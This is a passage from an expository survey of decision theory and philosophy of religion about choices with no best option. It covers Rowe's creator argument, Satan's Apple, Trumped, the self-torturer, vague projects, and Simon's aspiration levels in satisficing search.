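The Howard-Snyders anticipate this regress. They say that Jove could end it by picking a device arbitrarily, since otherwise he would create nothing. But if he can do that, he could have picked a world arbitrarily in the first place. They admit this and say that the device has "served its purpose" and that Jove would have been no worse if he had created world 777 without it.

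Grover thinks they can't give up the device so easily. They argued that Jove was as good as Juno because neither controlled the number. If Jove simply picks 777, he does control it. The argument that Thor can't be better than Jove because Thor's world is worse than Juno's then fails too, since it depends on Jove and Juno being equally good.

Grover is right about this, but the Howard-Snyders' main argument doesn't depend on the device. A creator who rejects every world that could be better will create nothing, which is worse than creating world 777. Like Schmidtz's argument about the wine, this is a reason to stop somewhere, but not a reason to stop at 777 rather than 1.

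### Could our world be unsurpassable?

Some philosophers deny that a creator faces a choice with no best option. Leibniz believed that there is a best possible world, and that God would not have created anything if there were not. Grover points out that creating nothing would not have solved the problem, since God could still have done better by creating some good world.

In *Infinite Value and the Best of All Possible Worlds*, Climenhaga (2018) defends the weaker claim that no world is better than ours, though others may be equally good or impossible to compare with it. He assumes that God exists and will never stop creating people, and that each person will eventually enjoy perfect and everlasting communion with God. On these assumptions, infinitely many people have infinitely good lives over all of time.

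The obvious way to improve such a world is to add another person. Climenhaga replies that God may already create every possible person. Or God's future choices may still be open, in which case there is no definite list of people to add to.

*In Defense of No Best World* (Rubio 2019) objects that a world of infinite value can still be improved. Suppose one world contains God and two delicious apples, worth 3 each, and another contains God and two rotten apples, worth −2 each. If God's value is infinite, both totals are infinite, but we can still compare the worlds item by item. God is equally valuable in both, and each delicious apple is worth 5 more than its rotten counterpart, so the first world is better by 10. This calculation requires a number system in which an infinite number minus itself is zero, so Rubio uses the surreal numbers.

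Rubio also criticizes Kraay's proposal that the best world contains every universe worth creating. That world could be improved by adding a second copy of each universe, then a third, and so on. If exact copies are impossible, universes that differ only in a small detail, such as some mathematician's favourite number, would serve the same purpose.

These arguments concern what a creator could make. They don't affect the genie's offer, because the options and their ranking are part of that example. But if Climenhaga is right, Rowe's argument fails even if the principle behind it is true.

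### Choosers who don't have to be perfect

The founder of a charitable trust doesn't claim to be the best possible being. If Rowe's principle applied to people, it would imply that someone could be morally better than a founder who closes the trust after fifty years. Hardly anyone would deny that, and it doesn't show that the founder did anything wrong. The regress of standards also threatens the founder less than it threatens Jove. The Howard-Snyders need Jove to have the highest reasonable standard, because otherwise Thor could surpass him, whereas the founder only needs a reasonable one.

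Van Inwagen (2024), in *Improvable Creations*, gives an example in which even a perfect person could always have done better. The Devil tells Susan, a perfect mother, to choose the probability that her son will come to a bad end. It must be greater than zero, so whatever she picks, she could have picked a smaller one. Van Inwagen thinks this obviously doesn't show that she is an imperfect mother.

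He is right that Susan is not at fault just because a better option exists. But unlike the genie's offer, her choice includes near-optimal options, so if she says one in a trillion trillion, she gives up almost nothing.

Van Inwagen anticipates the objection that such tiny risks don't matter and changes the story. The Devil now multiplies the risk by a huge number unknown to Susan, then lets her choose a number to divide the result by. This makes it harder to tell how close to zero she has come, but larger numbers still bring the risk as close to zero as anyone could want. The founder of the trust, by contrast, can't get close to the best result in this way. The example also doesn't excuse every choice, because a mother who picked a probability of one half would not seem perfect.

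Bruce Langtry's suggestion fits human choosers better. As Kraay reports it, Langtry thinks that some worlds are good enough, and that rejecting them for better ones would lead to paralysis rather than show a superior character. Kraay objects that this doesn't answer Rowe, who could accept that the demand for a better world leads to paralysis and conclude that a perfect creator is impossible. A similar reply wouldn't work in the founder's case, since nobody would conclude that founders are impossible. We have good reason to reject a demand that would prevent every founder from helping anyone.

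Many people also have limits that make their choices easier than Jove's. Grover imagines Freya, who is good and wise but not all-powerful. She uses Jove's standard and then creates the best world she can, which is world 1,000. She ends up with a better world than Jove, Juno or Thor without needing a random device or a higher standard. A founder whose trust must by law close within a century is in Freya's position.

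A founder without such a limit can still use the Howard-Snyders' test, which says that a reason for rejecting one option must not also count against the option chosen. Suppose the founder plans to close the trust in year 50 and rejects year 10 because waiting until year 11 would do more good. That reason also counts against year 50, because waiting until year 51 would do more good still. But if the trust could not afford to build a hospital until year 50, the founder can reject year 10 as too early for the hospital, and that reason does not count against year 50.

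Passing the test doesn't show that one hospital is enough, since the founder could build two by waiting longer. The founder can explain why year 50 is better than year 10 without giving a reason that would also rule out year 50. But the founder still has to explain to the patients a second hospital would have treated why the trust closed when it did.

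## Why can taking the better option at every step end in disaster?

The founder of the trust chooses a closing date once. Suppose instead that trustees meet every year and decide only whether to close the trust now or wait another year. Waiting a year and then closing always does more good than closing now, so a board that reasons this way every year never closes the trust or treats a patient. The owner of the EverBetter wine can likewise end up never drinking it, and a planning algorithm that can always postpone its reward can end up never collecting it. None of them would choose "never" from a list of dates, but a series of choices that each looked like an improvement can lead to it.

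### A day in Hell for two days in Heaven

Arntzenius and colleagues tell such a story, called "Trumped". Donald arrives in Purgatory, and God offers him a deal. If he spends tomorrow in Hell, he can spend the next two days in Heaven before returning to Purgatory forever. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. As he leaves Hell the next evening, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends one more day in Hell. God makes the same offer every evening, and Donald always accepts.

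| Deals accepted | Days in Hell | Days in Heaven | Net gain, in days of Heaven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| *k* | *k* | 2*k* | *k* |
| Every deal | Forever | 0 | Endless loss |

The last column assumes that a day in Hell cancels out a day in Heaven. Each extra deal then adds one day to the net gain, so the finite rows have the same structure as the genie's offer. But Donald gets his days in Heaven only after he stops accepting deals. If he accepts them all, he stays in Hell forever.

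Arntzenius and colleagues think Donald makes a simple mistake. Each evening he asks whether one more day in Hell is worth two more in Heaven, but he doesn't ask what he will do the following evening. If he is going to accept every later deal, tonight's deal gains him nothing. They add that the story leaves out facts he would need to decide well, such as whether God would come back with another offer after a refusal. If so, Donald could enjoy the days he has earned and take more deals later.

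### Satan's Apple

A harder case must involve someone who does think about later choices. In Satan's Apple, also from Arntzenius and colleagues, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. She faces no penalty for taking finitely many, but if she takes infinitely many, she loses her place in the Garden of Eden.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, adds numbers. The first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, and each piece is worth its size to Eve. Losing the Garden makes her 10 units worse off. Satan offers the pieces one at a time, faster and faster, and gets through all of them in two minutes.

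The seventh piece is worth 1/128. If Eve takes finitely many of the other pieces, she can add this one and still stay in the Garden. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she loses the Garden whether or not she takes this one. Either way, taking the piece leaves her 1/128 better off. The same reasoning applies to every piece, but if she takes them all she ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, whereas refusing them all would have left her with 0.

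Suppose Eve has to decide all at once which pieces to take. Each piece is worth taking whatever else she takes, but Arntzenius and colleagues argue that it doesn't follow that she should take them all. They compare her choice with choosing an outfit. If you have finitely many clothes, and your green trousers go better than any other pair with whatever else you might wear, then the best outfit must include them, since you could improve any outfit without them by changing trousers. This argument assumes that there is a best outfit, but Eve has no best set of pieces. She can improve any finite set by adding a piece, and any infinite set is worse than none.

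Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call the general problem "discontinuity at infinity". A sequence of choices converges to a limiting choice worth far less than the limit of their values. If Eve takes the first *n* pieces and no others, she gets 1 − 1/2^*n*, which approaches 1 as *n* grows. Taking every piece is the limit of these choices, but it is worth −9. The same failure of upper semicontinuity is why the wine has no best drinking day.

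Such a drop can occur even when every step seems to be a clear gain. In another story from Arntzenius and colleagues, a bank gives Donald ten numbered roubles at noon on condition that he burns the lowest-numbered one he has. It repeats the offer at 12:30, at 12:45 and so on, infinitely many times before one o'clock. His pile grows by nine roubles each time, yet he has none at one o'clock. He burned rouble 1 at noon, rouble 2 at 12:30, and every other rouble at some later time before one.

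Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A may pay a little for each swap and end up back where they started, but poorer. Philosophers often take such "money pumps" to show that these preferences are irrational. Eve's preferences contain no such cycle, but after taking every piece she would pay to return to the beginning, where Satan could start again. Bartha, Barker and Hájek conclude that if nothing can rescue her, arguments from money pumps are invalid.

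### Deciding one piece at a time

Arntzenius and colleagues think that when Eve decides about the pieces one at a time, what she should do depends on whether she can bind herself, meaning commit irrevocably to later choices, and on how she expects each choice to influence the ones that follow. If she is sure that taking the first piece would lead her to take all the others, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it.

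But suppose she can't bind herself and is sure that no choice she makes will affect any later one. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality then requires her to take every piece, even though she will lose the Garden as a result. Planning to stop after a million pieces wouldn't help, because when Satan offers the next piece, she will be free to drop the plan and have good reason to.

To make this conclusion easier to accept, they hand Eve's choices to infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece. Adviser 37 cares only about Eve and can't influence the other advisers, so the right advice is to take piece 37. Every adviser reasons this way, and their combined advice gets Eve expelled.

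Someone could avoid the conclusion without banning infinite cases by saying that each of Eve's choices is rational but the whole sequence is not. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this because a norm for whole sequences would have "no motivational force". People make particular decisions at particular times, and if each decision is rational, decision theory gives no further grounds for criticism. They think people in Eve's position suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

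Eve needs to bind herself even though she wants the same things throughout. Binding usually appeals to people who expect to change their minds. Ulysses, for example, had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens would make him want to steer toward them.

She also needs to keep her commitment to stop without any lapses. Suppose that after making it, she still has a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the others. With infinitely many pieces left, she will take infinitely many of them with probability 1. Arntzenius and colleagues credit this point to Jamie Dreier.

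### Binding leaves open where to stop

If Eve can bind herself, she might commit to taking only the first ten pieces, which is worth about 0.999. But committing to eleven is better, and twelve is better still. Binding turns her series of choices into a single choice with no best option. It keeps her from taking every piece, but she still needs a threshold for deciding which commitments are good enough.

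Eve's options have a ceiling, so she can get as close to the best conceivable result as she likes. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest that someone in her position should just pick a very large number. When there is no ceiling, as in Donald's case, they think even this vague advice can be given only relative to "some arbitrarily stipulated threshold". They prefer to rank the choices as better or worse, much as scalar consequentialists do, rather than ask which one is rational.

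Meacham wants to keep talking about what people ought to do, so he adopts a threshold. If no act is best, a person may choose any act whose value is within 1/10^*n* of the lowest value that no act exceeds, or, if the values have no upper limit, any act worth at least 10^*n* units, for some large *n*. Even with *n* as low as 3, Eve would have to take at least the first ten pieces if she takes them in order. Donald would have to accept at least 1,000 deals, which means nearly three years in Hell followed by about five and a half in Heaven.

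A threshold wouldn't protect Donald if he couldn't bind himself to a plan. After 1,000 deals it permits him to stop, but it also permits him to accept one more deal and then stop, since that is even better. The same is true the next evening. He could stay in Hell forever even though every evening he intends to do something the threshold permits.

### Is the inability to bind an excuse?

Meacham objects to blaming Eve's loss on her inability to bind herself. That defence relies on what Meacham calls the Binding Principle, which holds that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory of choice if it arises only for people who can't bind themselves. But being able to bind herself would give Eve extra options, so she would face a different decision. Saying she would have been fine with those options amounts to saying she would have been fine in some other situation.

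The Binding Principle would also excuse bad results in finite cases. Meacham discusses a man halfway between Damascus and Aleppo who believes that Death, an excellent predictor, is waiting in whichever city he will go to. As he walks toward one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there and turns back. Though he is thirsty and only an hour from either city, he wastes four hours in the desert. He then has to hurry to the nearer city before jackals come at nightfall. The theory that Arntzenius and colleagues defend recommends each change of direction. The principle would excuse the theory because the man would pick a city and walk there if he could bind himself.

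Meacham accepts that we shouldn't blame a theory for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding. But some theories can avoid Eve's bad result without it. One of them, "cohesive decision theory", tells people to do what they would have bound themselves to do at the start if they could have.

This theory also needs a threshold, because Eve has no best commitment. Suppose any commitment within 0.001 of the ceiling is good enough. When Satan offers the eleventh piece, stopping at ten and stopping at eleven are both good enough commitments, so she may either refuse the piece or take it. She has a similar choice at every later piece. She could therefore take them all by continually switching from one good enough commitment to another. Meacham notes that cohesive decision theory only makes stopping permissible. The theories of Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen can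 make it obligatory if the person has already planned to stop at that point.

### The self-torturer

Eve and Donald get into trouble only because the offers never end. If God made exactly 1,000 offers, Donald should accept them all, and if the apple were cut into 1,000 pieces, Eve could safely take every one. Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer (1990) seems to produce the same kind of trouble in a finite number of steps.

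Tenenbaum and Raffman's *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012) presents a version of the puzzle in which a woman wears a device that gives her a constant electric shock. Each time she turns its dial up one setting, she receives $100,000. The difference between neighbouring settings is too small to feel, so refusing the money seems foolish. But she can never turn the dial back, and the highest settings are agonizing. If she reaches them, she will wish she could return all the money, and pay extra, to be back at zero.

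Her preferences form a cycle because she prefers each setting to the one before it, but prefers the lowest to the highest. Donald and Eve's options, by contrast, have a consistent ranking. They lack a best option because their list of improvements never ends, while hers has a fixed number of settings.

Tenenbaum describes a more ordinary example in *Acting and satisficing*. A woman wants to run a marathon but also loves to sing. Whenever she could go out to train, she would rather sing for one more second, and one second makes no difference to her training. If she acts on that preference every time, she never trains and can't run the marathon, which matters more to her than any amount of singing.

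### The moment and the whole project

Tenenbaum and Raffman trace these problems to what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. Nobody can say exactly how much work a book needs, and missing any particular moment of work won't prevent the writer from finishing it. Buying milk on the way home is different, because if you pass the first six of seven shops, you have to stop at the seventh. Someone writing a book never reaches a moment when they must either work or give up on finishing.

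Tenenbaum therefore assesses a person's actions from two perspectives. From the perspective of the moment, the runner may sing, because she prefers to right now, or train, because training is part of a project she cares about. From the perspective of the whole project, she has to train enough to run the marathon. If she never trains enough, she has been irrational, even though no particular second of singing was irrational. He calls this "top-down irrationality".

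The runner would also go wrong if she trained at every opportunity, because singing matters to her too. Nor can she just sing as much as her training allows. According to Tenenbaum, there is no such maximum, because one more millisecond of singing would never ruin her training, or at least she could never know that it would. She can only aim for enough singing and enough training.

This is why Tenenbaum thinks people with vague projects have to satisfice. Even a perfectly rational runner with plenty of time to calculate would have no maximum to aim for. The runner can't rely on a fixed threshold either, because Tenenbaum denies that there is a precise number of hours at which the total becomes enough.

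On this account, the self-torturer has two projects, living a relatively painless life and making enough money. She is permitted to refuse an offer in order to avoid pain, but if she refused every offer, she wouldn't have enough money. She is rational if she stops at a setting that is acceptable for both projects.

She also doesn't need to choose the setting in advance. Bratman thinks if she plans to stop at setting 25, she should stick to the plan, because once she abandons it she can expect to continue to the end and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask why a rational person would expect that. She could stop at 26 instead, with another $100,000 and no noticeable increase in pain. They point out that people who take a break from writing a memo to browse the web usually stop in time to finish the memo, without deciding beforehand exactly when to stop.

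### Can a norm for the whole project move anyone?

Tenenbaum's account includes the kind of norm that Arntzenius and colleagues reject, since a whole pattern of choices can violate it even when no single choice does. But this norm comes from the runner's own wish to run a marathon, which she has at every moment and which gives her a reason to train now.

But she is also permitted to keep singing. The permission to train makes it reasonable for her to get up at six o'clock, but it doesn't explain why she gets up then and not a second later. Something else has to make her stop singing, and it resembles a weak ability to bind herself.

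In a note, Arntzenius and colleagues describe a man named Fred who has to say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is always indifferent between the two. He says "0" every time and gets nothing. They think that if he could have made winning more likely by forming an intention at the start, he was irrational not to form one. If he couldn't, or if he formed the intention and it failed, he made no irrational decision.

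Both sides can therefore agree that someone who can follow through on an intention should use that ability. They disagree about people who lack it. Tenenbaum and Raffman consider being able to stop in time part of being rational, whereas Arntzenius and colleagues consider it a useful power that a perfectly rational person might not have.

The two perspectives could also be applied to Satan's Apple. Eve has to refuse all but finitely many pieces to stay in the Garden, but she doesn't have to refuse any particular piece. She may therefore refuse any piece, and she has to refuse enough of them. This seems a better verdict than requiring her to take them all. It doesn't solve the version with the advisers, however, because each adviser makes only one choice and so has no series of choices to get right.

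### Is there a best setting after all?

The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) doubts that our aims are vague in the way Tenenbaum and Raffman suppose. It suggests that it is strange to aim at some vague level of sufficiency when writing a book, and that our interest in avoiding pain is graded instead. On a graded view, less pain is better at every level, and there is no blurred line between acceptable and unacceptable pain.

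If we can also add up the value of the money and the badness of the pain, the self-torturer must have a best setting. A sum of positive numbers can't be negative, so if the highest setting is worse than the lowest, at least one turn of the dial must have added pain that outweighed the money.

Elson (2016) illustrates this with a simple model in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*. Each setting adds money worth 5 units, while the badness of the pain is roughly 1.333 raised to the power of the setting, which grows slowly at first and then very fast. The net value peaks at about 32 units at setting 10. By setting 16, the self-torturer is worse off than when she started.

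Elson thinks the puzzle arises because real preferences are less precise than this, which makes it a version of the sorites paradox. In that paradox, removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. Most philosophers conclude that the claim about single grains must be false somewhere, even if nobody can say where. Likewise, not every turn of the dial is worthwhile, even if nobody can say which turn is the first that isn't. The self-torturer should stop somewhere in the borderline zone, where it is unclear whether a setting is the best one, because any setting outside that zone is clearly not the best.

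The same approach works for many vague projects. Elson imagines a shepherd who has ten hours to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path, but would rather watch television. If he needs exactly 15 stones and each takes half an hour to move, he should watch for two and a half hours and then start work. If the number of stones needed is vague, so is the time he should start, but it doesn't follow that he can always put it off.

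In 2012, Tenenbaum and Raffman had already raised an objection that also applies to Elson's account. They argue that if there were a best setting, strange consequences would follow for isolated choices. They describe Barry, whose chronic back pain is as bad as one of the settings on the dial. Scientists offer him $100,000 to take a single injection that will worsen it by less than he can feel. Surely he may accept. But if his pain already matches the best setting or a worse one, the theory Elson defends tells him to refuse. Tenenbaum and Raffman think he should take the money because no further injections will follow, so his project of a relatively painless life isn't at risk.

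Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, discusses a sharper version. A person starts at what they know is the best setting and may turn the dial only once, for $10,000. By stipulation, the next setting is worse even with the money included, but it still seems reasonable to take the money for a barely noticeable increase in pain. This might show that it is sometimes rational to prefer a worse result, but more probably it shows how hard it is to believe that the extra pain outweighs the money.

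Differences too small to feel remain a problem for everyone. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggested letting the self-torturer try the settings repeatedly and describe each one. If she called one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 percent of the time and the next 4 percent, that would be evidence that the second hurts slightly more. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that she may care only about how she feels now, not about how she would describe it on other occasions. Elson admits that if a turn of the dial really makes no difference to how she feels, it is hard to see what could justify refusing the money.

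Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe a smoker for whom every cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same small, independent risk of cancer. They argue that because each choice is like the last, the standard theory allows only always smoking or never smoking. But someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits hardly seems irrational. A defender of the standard theory could reply that for most people the pleasure changes from one cigarette to the next, so there could be a best point to stop.

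Even if Elson's solution works for the dial, it can't solve Eve's problem. It depends on another step not always being harmless. But for Eve another piece of apple is always harmless, because adding one to a finite number of pieces clearly leaves a finite number, with no vagueness involved. The self-torturer may have a best setting that she can't identify, in which case settling for a good one is a response to ignorance or vagueness. Eve has no best option, even though she knows everything about her options.

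### Avoiding a needlessly bad result

Andreou argues instead in *Choosing Well* (2023) that rational people can have disorderly preferences and still choose rationally. As Budolfson explains it, Andreou accepts that the self-torturer can rationally prefer each setting to the one before and still prefer the lowest to the highest. But people also sort options into categories, such as terrible, good and fantastic. If the categories are consistently ranked, it is irrational to choose an option from a lower category when a higher one is available. The self-torturer should therefore stop at a fantastic setting, even though she would prefer the next one.

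Budolfson replies that the standard theory can explain these categories too, because the fantastic settings are the ones near the best. Economists reason the same way about pollution, which may benefit society on balance up to some level and harms it beyond that. If this is right, the self-torturer doesn't need a separate rule about categories.

Budolfson also doubts that either theory would be much use to someone wearing the device. If she tried each setting for a moment, she wouldn't learn what it is like to live with that pain for years, or how much the money would be worth to her by then. By the time she was confident she had reached the fantastic settings, she might already have passed most of them.

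Donald doesn't have this problem, because he can work out exactly what any number of deals would bring him. Andreou's rule could help him if he has a highest category. For example, if his highest category is "fantastic" and it covers any net gain of at least 1,000 days, he should commit to accepting some finite number of deals, at least 1,000. But if he thinks 10,000 days would belong to a higher category, 100,000 to a higher one still, and so on without end, every commitment he could make falls into a needlessly low category. The rule would then permit none of them, and he still wouldn't know when to leave Hell.

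## How does an aspiration level bring a search to an end?

Donald could get out of Hell by setting a target, say a net gain of 1,000 days, and refusing further deals as soon as he reaches it. Psychologists call such a target an aspiration level. He could also meet the target by stopping later, but a rule to take the *first* option that reaches it gives him a single stopping point.

### Simon's house seller

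The rule comes from Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Simon imagines someone selling a house who counts any price above $15,000 as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. Any sensible seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even though both are satisfactory, but Simon argues that the seller may never have to compare them. Buyers turn up one at a time, and the seller has to accept or reject each offer before seeing the next. A seller who accepts $16,000 gives up the uncertain result of waiting longer, not a definite $25,000.

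The rule also saves a lot of work. Simon estimated that there are about 10^24 legal ways to play sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game. By looking for a clearly winning position instead of the best one, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of two positions he tried.

The satisfactory option a searcher ends up with depends on the order in which the options arrive. House offers arrive in no particular order, so the first one above $15,000 may be well above it. When options arrive in order of increasing value, as Donald's deals do, the first satisfactory option is also the worst satisfactory one. The search then ends exactly at the aspiration level, so the result depends entirely on where the searcher sets it.

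### Levels that rise and fall

Simon thought that aspiration levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. A falling level can end a search when the original level is out of reach. Suppose option *n* is worth 1 − 1/*n* and a searcher starts with a level of 2, which no option meets. If the level drops by 0.1 after each failure, it is 0.9 when the searcher reaches option 12, which is worth about 0.92, so the search ends there. Simon mentions that a more persistent searcher might keep the original level and look for further alternatives. In this series, that search would never end, because every option is worth less than 1.

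A rising aspiration level can keep a search going forever. Suppose EverBetter Wine is worth *n* on day *n*. An owner with a fixed level of 100 drinks it on day 100. If the level starts at 100 and rises by half a unit a day, the wine catches up on day 200. If it rises by a full unit a day, the wine never catches up. The owner also never drinks the wine if, each time it reaches the level, they decide the level was too easy and double it.

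Simon's principle that aspirations rise after success doesn't make a search endless, because he applies it to a sequence of separate choices. Success ends one search, and the higher level applies to the next. Radner's *Satisficing* (1975) models a process of this kind. An activity tends to improve while a manager works on it and to get worse while the manager is busy elsewhere. The manager returns to it when performance has dropped a set amount below its last target and stops when performance reaches that target again. Performance may overshoot, and the level it reaches becomes the next target. Radner proves that each search has a finite expected length. If each search also ends, on average, at least a fixed amount higher than the last, the targets rise without limit, but every search still ends because the manager raises the target only after stopping.

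Raising a level in the middle of a search can still be reasonable. Schmidtz describes a buyer who expects a long hunt in an unfamiliar neighbourhood but finds a satisfactory house within five minutes. Having learned something about the supply of houses, the buyer may conclude that the original level was too pessimistic and keep looking with a higher one. The owner of the wine, however, knew from the start that the wine would be worth 100 on day 100 and more on day 101, so reaching day 100 gives them no new reason to revise the level. If a searcher revises a level only in response to new information, the level will not change in a fully transparent case.

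### When costs supply the level

Searching usually costs something, and the cost can restore a best choice. Suppose option *n* is worth *n*, but reaching it costs a total of 0.01*n*². The net value is then *n* − 0.01*n*², which peaks at 25 when *n* = 50. Going from option 49 to option 50 adds 1 and costs 0.99, while going from 50 to 51 adds 1 and costs 1.01. However, some search costs leave the problem without a best choice. If each step cost half a unit, option *n* would have a net value of *n*/2, so every option would still be worse than the next.

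When options arrive at random, even a constant search cost can make it best to stop at a good-enough option. Radner cites a result about someone who draws values one at a time from a known probability distribution, pays the same amount for each draw, and wants to maximize the average of the largest value drawn minus the total cost. The best rule is to stop at the first value that reaches a fixed level. At that level, the expected improvement from one more draw equals its cost.

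Suppose the draws come from an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the probability of a value above *s* is e^(−*s*). The values have no upper limit, so a later draw could always beat the best one found. If the searcher already has *s*, one more draw improves on it by e^(−*s*) on average. The aspiration level is the value of *s* at which this improvement equals the cost *c*, which is −ln *c* if *c* is no more than 1.

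At a cost of 0.05 per draw, the aspiration level is about 3.0. About one draw in twenty reaches it, so the search takes an average of twenty draws and costs an average of 1 unit. The accepted value averages about 4, which leaves a net gain of about 3. The net gain would be about 2.6 with a level of 2 and about 2.3 with a level of 4.

The searcher here is a maximizer who settles for 3 because holding out for more would not be worthwhile. There is a best rule for when to stop drawing, even though there is no best value to draw. In Tenenbaum's terms, following this rule is not proper satisficing, since the rule is correct only as a means of maximizing.

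As the cost falls, the level rises. It is about 4.6 at a cost of 0.01 and about 13.8 at a cost of one millionth, when the search takes a million draws on average. At a cost of zero, the formula gives no level. The search is certain to reach any finite level eventually, and a higher level always leads to a better result, so there is no best level. But a searcher who never stops gets nothing. A costless search is therefore another waiting case, and the searcher has to set the level without the formula.

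A deadline, like a cost, can give a seller a reason to accept an offer. In an appendix, Simon shows that the best acceptance price on any day equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day and setting the best prices afterwards. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller has to take whatever comes on the last day. That last offer is worth $15,000 on average, so the day before, the seller should accept anything above $15,000. This raises the expected price to $16,250, so the seller should accept anything above that amount one day earlier. The acceptance prices for earlier days are calculated the same way.

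The level rises toward $20,000 as the number of remaining days increases. If there were no last day and waiting cost nothing, any level below $20,000 would be too low, but a seller who held out for the full $20,000 would almost certainly never sell. Simon notes that the calculation makes sense only if an infinite sum converges. He suggests that it could converge because offers get worse over time or because the seller discounts later money. He also suggests that the seller could set a price for the last day low enough to guarantee a sale.

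Even when a best aspiration level exists, calculating it takes a lot of knowledge. To calculate it, Simon's seller would need to know nearly everything about the offers that might arrive on every future day. Simon thinks real sellers start with a high price and adjust it as they see what offers come in, without calculating any probabilities.

Radner adds that in some fairly simple searches, no aspiration level describes the best policy. Suppose one kind of box contains only prizes worth 5, while another contains equal numbers of prizes worth 10 and 100. Someone who doesn't know which kind they have pays 1 unit for each draw. If they draw a 5, they should stop, because the box contains nothing better. If they draw a 10, they should continue, because the next draw improves on it by 45 on average. No aspiration level can produce this policy, because any level low enough to accept a 5 would also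 accept a 10.

### Levels from outside the search

If costs don't settle the level, the purpose of the search may. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, give the example of an animal that has to find food about once every two days to survive, so a feeding ground where it succeeds at least half the time is good enough. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, mention the operator of a cloud service who has promised to complete 99 percent of requests within a set time. Each of these levels has a reason and doesn't depend on what else is available. Someone who wants the wine for a daughter's wedding also has a reason to open it on a particular day. But if the owner only wants to drink the best wine possible, that purpose doesn't set a level.

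Schmidtz explains why people settle for a good-enough option by looking at their other aims. To adapt his example, I might want better clothes because I care about my appearance, and care about my appearance because I want a promotion, and so on up to the aim of making my life as a whole go well. A *local* optimizer wants one part of life to go as well as possible, while a *global* optimizer wants this for life as a whole. A global optimizer will often settle for a good-enough wardrobe or house, because finding the best one would take time and energy from everything else.

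This works well for houses, but it relies on the search competing with other aims. Schmidtz also says people can impose such constraints on a narrower pursuit only from the perspective of a broader one. The genie offers well-being for a whole life, so someone who cares only about their own life has no broader aim from which to set a limit. The same is true of a founder who cares only about doing as much good as possible.

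Past experience is a third possible source. It shows what is attainable, which helps a buyer who knows little about the market, but it doesn't show how much is enough. If every past search has succeeded, a searcher who relies on experience will keep raising the level. Schmidtz readily sees why people should aim higher as more comes within reach, but he finds it harder to see why they should also raise their standard for a satisfactory situation, since this can stop them from appreciating how well their lives are going.

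Specific aims make it easier to set an aspiration level in advance. Schmidtz reports that the philosopher Jay Rosenberg listed the features he wanted in a house and decided to buy the first house that had at least 85 percent of them. The first one he saw had exactly 85 percent, and he bought it. Rosenberg measured houses against his own list rather than against the best house on the market, so a better house elsewhere would not have raised his threshold.

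### Deciding how long to decide

Choosing a level takes time too. Schmidtz points out that someone comparing brands of toothpaste would need another search to work out when further comparison stops being worth the trouble, and the information they needed for it might not be worth gathering just to choose toothpaste.

Thorstad (2022) illustrates the resulting regress in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* with a decision about how much to save for retirement. The choice among amounts is D0. People usually deliberate before they choose, so a fuller description, D1, adds the ways of deliberating about the amount. A person can also think about which of those ways to use, which gives D2, and so on to D3 and beyond. If a rational choice at each stage first required a rational choice at the next, nobody could ever save rationally.

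The regress resembles Yu's regress of standards, except that each of Yu's higher standards improves on the last. Thorstad observes that thinking at higher levels quickly takes more effort, while the benefits soon shrink. For most decisions it is therefore best to stop after a level or two, even if nobody can say exactly where.

Some theorists answer the regress by making the rationality of an action depend on the rationality of the deliberation that led to it. One version shows that the ever-richer problems converge on a final one that includes every possible action and every way of deliberating. The best option in that problem then determines what is rational at all lower levels. Another version shows that beyond some level, rational deliberation always leads to the same action.

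Thorstad doubts that people with limited minds face problems with so many levels, since the final problem typically appears only after uncountably many steps. His main objection is that this approach forces us to judge actions and deliberation alike. He illustrates this with a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Because checking every quick answer would take too much effort, any sensible policy for deciding when to check will let some mistakes through, so a rational policy can still lead to an irrational answer.

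Thorstad's own answer is to judge each level separately: the action, the deliberation behind it, and the choice of how to deliberate. How much to save is then a different question from how long to think about it, and a person can answer the first well without having answered all the higher-level questions.

Suppose a traveller wants a hotel room under $150, within five miles of a conference, with three stars and breakfast, and books the first one that qualifies. The traveller may end up in a barely satisfactory room and miss an excellent $100 room six miles away. If we judge the search method separately from the room it led to, we can say that the method was good and also that the traveller had more reason to book the other room.

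Separating the levels of search doesn't determine when to stop thinking. Radner suspects that at some level it is no longer useful to assume that people search optimally for a better way to search. An aspiration level is useful at that point because a person can apply it without first working out whether it is the best one.

### Learning from noisy results

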